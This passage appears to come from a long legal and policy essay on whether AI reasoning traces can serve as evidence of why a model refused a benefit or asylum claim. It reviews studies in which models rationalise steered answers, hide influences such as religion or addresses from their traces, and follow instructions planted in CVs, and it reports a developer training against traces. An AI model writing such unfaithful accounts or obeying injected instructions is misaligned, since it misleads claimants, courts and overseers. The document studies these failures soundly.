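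The kind of question matters as well as its difficulty. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models just before they wrote their first word of reasoning. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Every probe scored above 0.99 on judgments of whether someone's behaviour was socially acceptable, while scores on logical deduction ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Judging an asylum seeker's story implausible looks more like judging social acceptability than like logical deduction.

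Cox and colleagues then changed the internal signal that the probe had found, which often reversed the answer. In the new trace, the model tended either to invent a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or to state true facts and draw a conclusion that did not follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report the same tendency in models deciding whether to use a software tool. Their interventions reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models often rationalised the change in their traces.

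The experiments show that a model can write a supporting argument for a conclusion that something else has determined, although nobody tampers with a council's model in this way while it processes a claim. An appellant could easily spot an invented fact, since she knows her own circumstances, but she would find it much harder to spot a selective account of true facts.

### Why a trace can matter and still change little

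Another approach is to switch the reasoning off and see whether the outcome changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five frontier models 100 moral dilemmas with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed between 1 and 9 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model, but between 9 and 19 per cent of the ethical theories the models named as their basis. Some of this was chance, because verdicts and theories also varied when Madur repeated a run with the same settings. The models used light reasoning settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested whether smaller models complied with or refused users' requests. Switching reasoning on left 70 to 97 per cent of those decisions unchanged.

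*MoReBench* (2025) appears to suggest the opposite. Researchers gave models moral dilemmas with a ready-made trace that argued against each model's original choice. The models changed their choice in 80.7 to 92.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.3 to 9.3 per cent when the trace was a human expert's argument for their original choice. The study concludes that traces are probably faithful in moral reasoning.

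The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows that a model will follow an opposing argument if someone supplies one, but not how often the model would write one itself. When Cox and colleagues replaced traces with dots, the answer changed at most 20 per cent of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading argument on one of those tasks, spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

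A refused asylum seeker could therefore be right that a different trace would have led to her being granted asylum, even though the prompt made such a trace very unlikely. Her lawyers would need to find what in the prompt made the trace favour refusal, and the trace might not mention it.

### Picking out the steps that mattered

A lawyer who reads a long trace will naturally look for the sentence on which the decision turned. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals it. They stopped a trace at each step and had the model complete it 50 times from that point. The importance of a step was the change it made to the chance of reaching the original answer:

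importance = (chance of the same answer with the step included) − (chance just before the step)

In a geometry problem, one trace contained two similar remarks about a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second led the model to correct the position of a point and raised the chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent, an importance of 0.42.

In the main maths tests on a small model, only 1.8 per cent of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Other language models asked to identify those steps from the text did better than guesswork but fell far short of the best achievable score. Special training helped them most with traces that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached about half that score, compared with only 10 to 20 per cent of it for traces that ended correctly. The tests used only machine readers, so a judge or caseworker might do better, but the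 fact that a passage looks decisive is weak evidence that it was.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test. They gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, with and without a cue that the writer was not. Adding the cue reduced the share of traces with at least one step that affected the answer from 58 per cent to 15 per cent, because the cue had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. Even a sentence that mentioned the cue might then have no effect of its own.

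This complicates the remark about carelessness in Ms Doyle's file. An engineer could show that the model would have refused her just as often without that sentence. That wouldn't prove her moves were irrelevant, as the council might claim, because the four addresses would still be in the prompt and could have influenced the answer from the start. To test whether the addresses mattered, the engineer would have to change the application as well as the trace.

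### Which decisions need a written trace

The best argument for relying on traces accepts that they are often unfaithful. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that traces can be highly informative anyway, especially when a model could not do the task without them. Du and colleagues cite Sydney Von Arx's version of the point, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A comment in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's hint-test paper, gives the underlying reason. With one step left implicit, it runs as follows:

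1. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token.
2. Using an obvious hint takes very little calculation, so a hint can affect the answer without appearing in the trace.
3. In a long piece of reasoning, each step needs the result of the one before, and the whole will not fit into that limited calculation. (This is the implicit step.)
4. The model therefore has to write out intermediate results, and a reader can inspect them.

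The argument explains why hint tests may make traces in difficult work look worse than they are. It also fits Jia and Mu's results and those of Boppana and colleagues. But it shows only that the trace will contain the working the task requires, not that it will contain everything else that affected the answer. A prejudice against people who move often is as easy to apply as a hint, and could influence one choice within a long and otherwise accurate calculation.

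Some official decisions resemble the favourable case. For example, a self-employed claimant may have earnings that vary from month to month, expenses to deduct and several allowances that depend on one another. A model might well need to write out each figure, and a mistake in one would probably carry through to the award. The trace would then be good evidence of where the calculation went wrong, although a tribunal needs that evidence least in this kind of decision. Ms Doyle's own case is probably too simple. Adding two pensions and comparing the total with a limit is easier than most school maths problems, so a capable model could make a mistake in its written sum and still reach the right result.

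Credibility assessments are harder to classify because a model may need written reasoning for only part of the work. To assess an asylum seeker's account, it might need to write out a comparison of dates across two interviews, a statement and a medical report, and its trace could show that it confused two of them. Concluding from a few inconsistencies that she is lying requires no long calculation, and the model could have leaned towards that conclusion from the first page of the interview. Her lawyers therefore have more reason to trust the trace on how the model compared the dates than on why it disbelieved her.

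A public body could get a rough idea of how much the trace shapes the answer in its own cases by running the model on past files with and without reasoning and comparing the accuracy. Cox and colleagues found that reasoning raised one Gemma model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, but lowered it on social judgments from 89.8 to 88.6 per cent. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of the trace's influence, since Lanham and colleagues found tasks on which the trace often changed the answer without making it more accurate.

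### Training that rewards good-looking traces

The link between trace and answer also depends on how a developer trains the model. In one common method, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader scores only the answer, training changes the trace only in ways that help the answer, but if it also scores the trace, the model can score better by writing reasoning that looks good. Suppose a grader marked down every trace that gave nationality as a reason for refusal. The model might stop using nationality or just stop mentioning it, and both would earn the same score.

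Developers have let this happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the trace to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second such incident. That share does not show how much the traces changed. Redwood Research mainly cares about using traces to catch a model that intends to misbehave, and thinks the error makes them significantly less useful for that. An appellant has a similar problem, because she cannot tell from reading a trace whether training has made it less candid.

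### Summaries and the pressure of litigation

Summaries also weaken the link. The model's answer followed from the raw trace, so experiments that edit raw traces cannot show that the answer depended on anything in a summary written by another model. Summaries are also likely to cut hesitations and repetition, even though the changes of mind that Boppana and colleagues studied are among the more informative parts of a trace. Madur searched the reasoning that providers displayed, which for OpenAI's model was a summary, for words linked to the ethical theory each model had named. The displayed reasoning did not consistently support the theory named. The search worked much better for some providers than others, and Madur treats it only as a rough check.

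Legal exposure could have an effect similar to that of training. Caputo describes how decades of litigation have led American agencies into "defensive documentation". When the government recently revised its limit on fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years and a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires a "concise general statement". Officials write at such length partly because they expect opponents to search the text for faults.

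If courts begin to rely on traces, public bodies will have reason to prefer models whose traces survive review. A council might compare two models on old cases and reject the one whose traces kept mentioning claimants' addresses. It might also instruct its chosen model to discuss only the statutory criteria. Suppliers would learn which models sell. This could all happen without anyone intending to hide anything. Some of the changes could improve the decisions, but they could also make the traces tidier without making the decisions fairer.

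Officials face the same pressure when they write documents themselves. Caputo's agencies produced defensive documents long before they had language models, and an official who has lost one appeal will word the next letter more carefully. Courts still accept such documents as evidence, so it would be inconsistent to reject traces for this reason alone.

The reply is sound within its limits, but accepting it means losing one of the main attractions of a trace, which is that nobody wrote it with a court in mind. The pressure can also act faster on a model, because a new instruction in the prompt changes every trace the council produces from that day, while a caution to one official changes only that official's letters. The new instruction does at least leave a record, so Ms Doyle's adviser could ask for earlier versions of the prompt and for any tests in which the council compared models. The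 adviser could then check whether remarks about addresses disappeared from the traces while refusals of people who move often continued at the same rate.

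## Tests on decisions about people, and the comparison with human reasons

Few of the experiments that plant hints or edit traces test decisions about applicants. Other researchers have tested models on loans, jobs and benefit refusals, and the models' traces and explanations also left out important things. One defence of the trace is that human officials explain their decisions no better, and some well-known experiments support this.

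### Applications that differ in one fact

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A separate model suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with a given characteristic and one without. The researchers flagged a characteristic as an unmentioned influence if the approval rates for the two versions differed by more than chance would explain and the traces cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

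The flagged influences moved approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The applicant's debts were the same share of income in both, but the model treated that share as an insurmountable problem in one trace and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and it did not cite religion in either. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

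Ms Doyle's addresses could have worked the same way, by changing how the model read an ambiguous pension figure. Some of the other influences are also plausible in a benefits office. Two Gemma models approved loans more often when the application showed good English (by 3.5 and 4.8 points) or had a formal tone (by 3.3 and 4.4 points). All the gender and race effects the researchers flagged favoured women and minority groups, so an appellant can't assume that a hidden influence disadvantages the groups that usually face discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended characteristic.

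Other hiring studies disagree about the size of such effects. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found racial and gender gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. The traces did not reveal the bias. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias linked to names in four other models. A council would therefore have to test its own model with its own prompt.

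Models seem much steadier when the law sets a numerical limit. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to cases under five immigration rules, such as a minimum income for sponsors and a one-year deadline for asylum claims. Across eight models, the stories shifted outcomes by only 0.8 per cent, and had no effect on decisions about the asylum deadline. Ms Doyle's income limit is a rule of this kind, as long as nobody disputes the figures.

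Models' stated reasons may be less stable than their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) had models choose between two options in a hospital setting, then made the options equal on one attribute at a time. Depending on the attribute, GPT-5-mini changed its choice in 9 to 24 per cent of cases and its stated reason in 17 to 43 per cent. This is weaker evidence that the reasons are unreliable than it appears, because a model should give a different reason once the original no longer distinguishes the options, even if its choice stays the same.

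### When the decision changes but the evidence does not

Roy and colleagues also examined how a model's justification changes when someone gets it to make a different decision. They used synthetic CVs (210 across 14 jobs in the whole audit). In some runs, a user with no authority to change the hiring rules told the model to waive a required qualification. In others, the CV contained an instruction to the model. Without safeguards, the models obeyed the unauthorised user 65 per cent of the time. Rules on who could change what reduced this to 6 per cent.

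The researchers then compared 2,191 pairs of assessments in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the instruction sought. The model switched to the decision the instruction sought in 93 pairs, and its justification had a new fault in all 93. When it kept its original decision, its justification had a new fault in only 8 of 2,098 pairs. In one example, the model moved a candidate from "reject" to "shortlist" and also changed its finding on a qualification from "not met" to "met", with a matching explanation.

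The figure of 93 out of 93 is less surprising than it looks, because the CV had not changed and a justification for the opposite result was almost bound to conflict with either the CV or the decision. The audit measured whether the justification was consistent with both, but did not establish what caused the model's decision. But an appellant can run the same check without expertise by comparing each finding in the trace with her application. If an official had told the model to refuse Ms Doyle, a pension figure that does not match her form might be the first sign.

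### A true reason that does not help

A true reason for a refusal can still mislead the applicant about what to do next. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets when explaining the refusal. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

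Changing the facts in an explanation can reverse a refusal only if the facts the applicant could change include at least one from every set of facts that is enough for a refusal on its own. Arunkumar calls an explanation that passes this test "recourse-valid". In the housing case, the assets and the home were each enough for a refusal, but the explanation gave the applicant only the assets to change. Changing them would leave the home as a reason to refuse.

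The study scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models under seven sets of rules, three of them for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. When a refusal had several grounds, frontier models passed the test 92 to 99 per cent of the time, mid-sized open models 44 to 97 per cent, and small ones 23 to 70 per cent. Switching on reasoning raised the pass rates of four open models from a range of 40 to 77 per cent to a range of 89 to 99 per cent. When a refusal had four or more independent grounds, even the frontier models averaged 84 per cent.

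Passing the test means only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. Arunkumar had 13 models address the applicant and then applied the exact changes they proposed, which reversed the refusal in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Three models judged whether the stated reasons were true and rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations as correct or nearly so, but these ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge separated them almost perfectly.

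Suppose that Ms Doyle's savings also put her over a separate limit, but her letter mentions only income. She could prove that the council misread her pension and still lose, because the First-tier Tribunal might refuse her on the savings instead. If a trace worked through the savings rule, her adviser could learn of the problem before the appeal. It is not known whether traces name the grounds that explanations omit, since Arunkumar did not examine traces. In this study, the decisions came from rules, and the models only explained them. A council can reduce the problem by telling the model to list every rule that bars the claim. That instruction raised the pass rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 points.

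### How detailed explanations affect their readers

A council might have a second model check the first model's decisions, with access to its trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a thorough-looking trace would make the second model check less carefully. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria, using reviews as evidence. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and when it broke one, the evidence always included a review that exposed the fault. The recommendations came with no trace, a short trace, a detailed trace, or a detailed trace with an added claim that the criterion at issue had been double-checked.

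The overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the faulty recommendations whichever trace they received, but they also wrongly rejected more of the correct ones. When the reviews did not state which restaurant they described, wrongful rejections rose from 39 per cent with no trace to 60 per cent with a detailed one. The most susceptible model's rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent with the falsely reassuring trace, while the rates for two Claude models changed much less. Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced wrongful rejections in every model, but the trace still affected the three susceptible ones.

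Per thousand recommendations, half of them faulty, the detailed trace would prevent seven missed errors and add 105 wrongful rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The balance could differ for benefits, because a claimant whose refusal is wrongly flagged loses little if an official then reviews it. Restaurant choices are also very different from benefit decisions, and the researchers wrote the traces from templates. The study suggests that a false claim of checking does little harm when the overseer has the evidence. It does not show what happens when the payslip that would expose the error is missing.

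People seem to react differently from these overseers, at least when the explanation is addressed to them. In a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case in a court that had used AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest were given no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale with an explanation. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the first kind of explanation and 4.33 with the second.

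The researchers present this as a way to strengthen trust in the courts, which is reasonable if the explanations are accurate. But they compared giving an explanation with giving none, so the results don't show that people can tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible. If people can't, a fluent trace that omits what actually influenced the decision could persuade someone with a good case not to appeal. The participants also only imagined losing a case, and a claimant who has actually lost rent money may be harder to placate.

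### The parity argument

Human officials can be wrong about their own reasons too, as Caputo has pointed out. That suggests an argument for giving a trace the same treatment as an official's account:

1. Officials often misreport what moved them, without realising it.
2. The law accepts an official's statement of reasons without proof that it is faithful.
3. A model's trace is at least as faithful as an official's statement.
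4. No other difference between them justifies treating them differently.
5. The law should therefore accept a trace on the same terms as an official's statement.

The classic evidence for the first premise comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

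In choice-blindness experiments, people defend choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and handed participants the one they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing a feature that their original choice lacked.

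In both experiments, the explanation came after the choice, so the closest match in Ms Doyle's file is the explanation that the council's lawyers requested in June. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than afterwards. A model also writes its trace before it answers, but the loan study shows that even then it can leave out something that influenced its answer.

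The evidence closest to official decisions concerns judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

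The usual interpretation is that sympathy influenced the judges. But there were only about 30 judges, and the defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse. Posner and Saran (2026) add in *Judge AI* that a judge might have considered remorse relevant to the defendant's state of mind. Even if sympathy did matter, the experiment shows this only by comparing groups, so nobody could say which judges would have decided differently. Ms Doyle faces the same difficulty with her trace. The first premise is still well supported as a general claim about people.

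### Is a model at least as faithful?

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same appeal, running each of the appeal's four versions 25 times. The model followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The model's one-paragraph reasons cited precedent in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. The judges' reasons contradicted their rulings in three cases, but the model's never did. Law students had behaved more like the model than like the judges, according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

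This supports the third premise less than it appears to, because sympathy did not affect the model's decisions and so there was no such influence for its reasons to disclose. The more relevant result came when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. The defendant's character, though irrelevant, then affected the model's verdicts, and its reasons still did not mention this influence, just as the judges' reasons had not. Posner and Saran's description implies that the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of the judges' pattern.

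Newer models gave mixed results. Of eight sets of runs in which a model read the full documents, four showed an effect of sympathy, one of them in the reverse direction. GPT-4.1 showed the effect at one randomness setting but not at another. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had worked from summaries. That is hard to reconcile with their method, since GPT-4o received the full text of the agreed facts and the briefs, which contained the cues.

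The third premise is therefore unproven. GPT-4o's paragraphs were closer to a refusal letter than to a trace, and no study described here compares officials' statements with models' traces on the same files. The judges' 45 per cent and the loan study's 6 points or less don't show that the model is more honest, because the tasks and the influences were different.

The second premise is true, but it is not enough to support the argument's conclusion. Since *Morgan*, American courts have rarely let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision, which does not mean the courts have found the stated reasons accurate. A statement of reasons commits a public body to particular grounds, and a council could commit itself to the grounds in a trace in the same way if an official adopted them. Treating models and officials alike therefore supports using the trace as a statement of reasons.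 It does not justify treating the trace as proof of what caused the model's decision, because courts do not have that proof for officials either.

### Differences between an official and a model

Critics of the fourth premise can point out that an official can answer questions and take responsibility. Where a court allows questions, she can say whether she opened the file, which documents she read and whether a manager told her to refuse. A model's later explanation cannot replace that evidence. An official also has a reason to be careful, because she risks her job if she signs a false statement.

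These advantages are real, but they mostly guard against lies and neglect, and do little about influences the official is unaware of. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied the effect of position when asked directly, and a judge under questioning might sincerely deny any sympathy for the defendant. The council also remains responsible when a model drafts the decision, because it chose the model and can answer for its testing. An official who had examined the file herself would still give better evidence of what she had read and done than a trace would.

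A more serious difference is that a model can repeat the same error across all its cases. One official's prejudice affects only her own cases, and a colleague who reconsiders a refusal may not share it. If the council uses the same model for reconsideration, the model will probably repeat the error. Suppose an irrelevant characteristic lowers a model's approval rate by four percentage points, and 50,000 people with that characteristic apply each year. The model would refuse about 2,000 more of them each year than if it ignored the characteristic, and very few of the traces might mention the reason.

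Human errors do not always cancel out, though. The judges in the war crimes experiment leaned the same way as a group, and officials who share training and targets may too. Posner and Saran think differences in judges' outlooks may be a strength that a single model cannot replicate, since its answers vary from run to run only by chance.

An error repeated across many cases is also easier to find. If about half of all claims succeed, then by a standard calculation an auditor needs roughly 2,450 files from each of two otherwise similar groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of four percentage points in their success rates. A model used across a large authority could decide that many cases in months, whereas one official might never do so. However, the evidence would be in the outcome figures, and a claimant with only a single trace would have to persuade the council to release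 them.

Finally, a council can re-run a model on the same file with one fact changed, but it cannot make an official forget Ms Doyle's case and decide it afresh. Spamann and Klöhn needed separate groups of judges for this reason, while Posner and Saran could put every version of the appeal to the same model. Courts accept officials' accounts partly because they have no practical way to test them, but a model that the council still has can be tested. If the council has the model and the original prompt but offers only the trace, a court has good reason to give the trace less weight than an official's honest statement. If the model no longer exists, that reason does not apply, and the comparison with human officials becomes much more persuasive.

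## Model traces under the law of evidence

A court may have to decide whether it can consider a trace before it decides how much to trust it. That depends largely on what the party offering the trace wants to prove. Suppose Ms Doyle's trace contains a list of her pensions, a remark that someone who moves so often may have filled in the form carelessly, and the conclusion that her income is too high. The table lists four things that she or her council might use the trace to prove.

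| What a party wants to prove | Where this matters | What an authentic copy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model generated this text on 3 March | Every other use depends on it | Nothing, if the copy is complete |
| The text mentions her addresses, or does not mention them | Claims that the council considered something irrelevant | Whether the addresses affected the answer |
| The model recommended refusal because of her income, or because of her moves | Judicial review and discrimination claims | Whether the trace is faithful |
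| Her pensions exceed the limit | Merits appeals | Whether the figures are right |

Relevance is rarely an obstacle. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an item is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The other requirements vary much more from row to row.

### Proving that the text is the original

Authentication is proof that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The American standard is low, because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach that conclusion. For computer output, the party usually relies on Rule 901(b)(9), describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. A public body's engineer could certify that its server stores each token with a timestamp as the model generates it.

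For a trace, "accurate" could mean that the stored text matches what the model generated, or that it correctly describes what caused the model's decision. An engineer can honestly certify the first without knowing what caused the refusal. The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, makes a similar distinction, noting that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

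The low standard for authentication could cause trouble if a council has run the same file several times, because every trace is an authentic output of the model. A useful certificate would therefore identify the run by its time, prompt, model version and settings. It should also state whether the text is the raw trace or a summary, since an authentic summary proves only what the summarising model wrote.

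Someone could also fabricate a trace. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) on fabricated material, including text, but has not proposed adopting it. Under the draft, a party who alleged fabrication by generative AI would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has found few cases that need such a rule. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. A claimant who suspected that an agency had replaced her trace would struggle to produce evidence of fabrication, because that evidence would be in the agency's own logs.

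Authentication is simpler in English civil courts. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, an officer of a public authority can sign a certificate that a document is part of the authority's records, and the court may then receive it without further proof. Ms Doyle's council could certify the trace in her case in a few minutes.

### Hearsay when the author is a machine

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. American courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement, though there are many exceptions. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, which seems to leave machines out. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeal court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed and labelled on a satellite image was not hearsay. The court treated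 concerns about the program's accuracy as a matter for authentication.

Roth writes in *Machine Testimony* that courts have treated machine output variously as hearsay, as a physical object, and as a method behind a human expert's opinion, and calls the results incoherent. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks hearsay law probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

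The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to cover AI. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If AI statements counted as hearsay, courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

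Bellin's change would make no difference to someone who only wants to prove that the model generated a text or that the text mentions her addresses, because neither use depends on the text being true. If she offered the trace to prove why the model recommended refusal, she would be relying on its truth and would need a way around the hearsay rule. The most likely one is the provision on an opposing party's statements, which covers statements that the party adopted or that its agent made. The agency could not use that provision for its own trace. It might instead use the exception for public records, which in civil cases covers factual findings from an official investigation unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Research on unfaithful traces would then be relevant to whether the court should admit the trace at all.

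A trace can also contain ordinary hearsay. If the model copied a landlord's claim that a tenant had moved out, the landlord is still the source of that claim. Copying the claim into a trace does not turn it into machine output or make it more reliable.

English civil courts have not excluded hearsay since the Civil Evidence Act 1995. They decide what weight to give it, and the factors the Act lists for them to consider include how soon after the events the statement was made, whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent matters, and whether the statement is an edited account. These factors were written with people in mind, but they suit a trace quite well. A second model's summary of a trace is an edited account, and the council that wrote the first model's prompt may have a motive to misrepresent matters, even if the model may have none.

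### Reliability and proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert evidence. The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. If an expert relies on an AI system, the court examines that system too. But a party might avoid this examination by submitting the system's output without an expert.

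Proposed Rule 707 was an attempt to close this gap. The 2025 text, quoted in Zierman's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if it would have counted as expert testimony from a human witness. The judiciary's senior rules committee agreed to publish the draft for comment. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that only the Justice Department voted against publication, and that the judge who chaired the drafting committee did not yet know whether the rule should go ahead.

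The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the proposed rule's term "machine-generated" was too broad. One trial lawyers' association, cited by the law firm Proskauer, feared that the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage. Other critics thought the rule was too narrow because it would apply only where a party admitted that AI had produced the evidence. Still others objected to the cost of technical experts. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a notice from a conservative legal foundation, argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Some commenters thought there was not yet a problem that needed a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without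 experts, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to proceed with the rule for the time being. It rewrote the text, which now:

- covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated;
- ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence;
- lets the court accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances;
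- requires reasonable notice to the other side.

The committee planned to have technology experts and lawyers examine this version at an autumn meeting, which LexVisio (2026) dates to 15 October. LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil court rules, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to discuss whether anyone could properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

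Rule 707 is still a draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Before the autumn meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. American courts will therefore have to apply the existing rules to traces for some time.

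The redraft is still a useful guide to how a careful court might treat a trace. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that make recommendations, so it would cover a model like the one Ms Doyle's council uses. It applies only, however, to evidence that would otherwise need an expert. Anyone can add two pensions or check whether a page mentions four addresses, but a claimant who offered a trace to prove why a language model recommended refusal would probably have to hire an expert, which most benefit claimants might be unable to afford.

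The committee's explanatory note also says that when nobody can explain a system, a court should usually find that the party has not proved it reliable. An expert might still persuade the court by describing how the developer trained the system and citing studies that show a low error rate. For a trace, it is critical which error rate the studies measure. An agency might show that its model decided 98 of 100 old claims correctly. That would be good evidence that the model's answers are reliable, but it would not show that the traces report what influenced those answers. To show that, the agency would need something like a hint test on its own model.

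### Hearings where the strict rules do not apply

Most people who challenge a benefit refusal never reach a trial where these rules would apply in full. Agencies and tribunals usually accept a much wider range of evidence. The rules matter more when someone sues a bank or employer in federal court over an automated refusal.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales had claimed disability benefits for a back injury. At his hearing, he and his doctor testified that he was disabled. The agency refused the claim, relying on written reports from doctors who had examined him but did not attend. Perales argued that the reports were hearsay. By six votes to three, the Court held that they could be substantial evidence against him, even though live witnesses had contradicted them. He could have required the doctors to attend but had not asked for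 this.

The Court trusted these reports partly because the doctors had examined Perales themselves, had no apparent bias, used standard tests and reached broadly consistent findings across several specialties. A trace has few of these qualities. Nobody can summon the model for questioning, although a claimant might summon the engineer who runs it. An American hearing officer could therefore easily admit a trace and still have good reason to give it little weight.

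A trace would be particularly weak as proof of facts about the claimant, because the model took those facts from the file. If a claimant's form shows two pensions and the trace lists the same two, the trace adds no evidence about her income. A refusal that rested on a trace alone would be open to challenge, since the court would look for the form or the pension statements behind it.

Ms Doyle's First-tier Tribunal may also admit evidence that a civil court would exclude, and it may consider material that the council did not have when it refused her. If the trace helped the tribunal find a mistake in the calculation, the tribunal could correct the award without deciding whether the trace was hearsay or whether it was faithful.

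When American courts review an agency's decision, they normally work from the administrative record, so the question is whether the model's trace belongs in that record. If it does, the court can read it as part of the material before the agency, rather than treating it as a trial exhibit that needs an expert. The court must then decide what the trace proves, which is harder. A judge might accept that the agency considered the claimant's pensions, because the trace covers them and an official read it, but decline to infer that nothing else affected the result.

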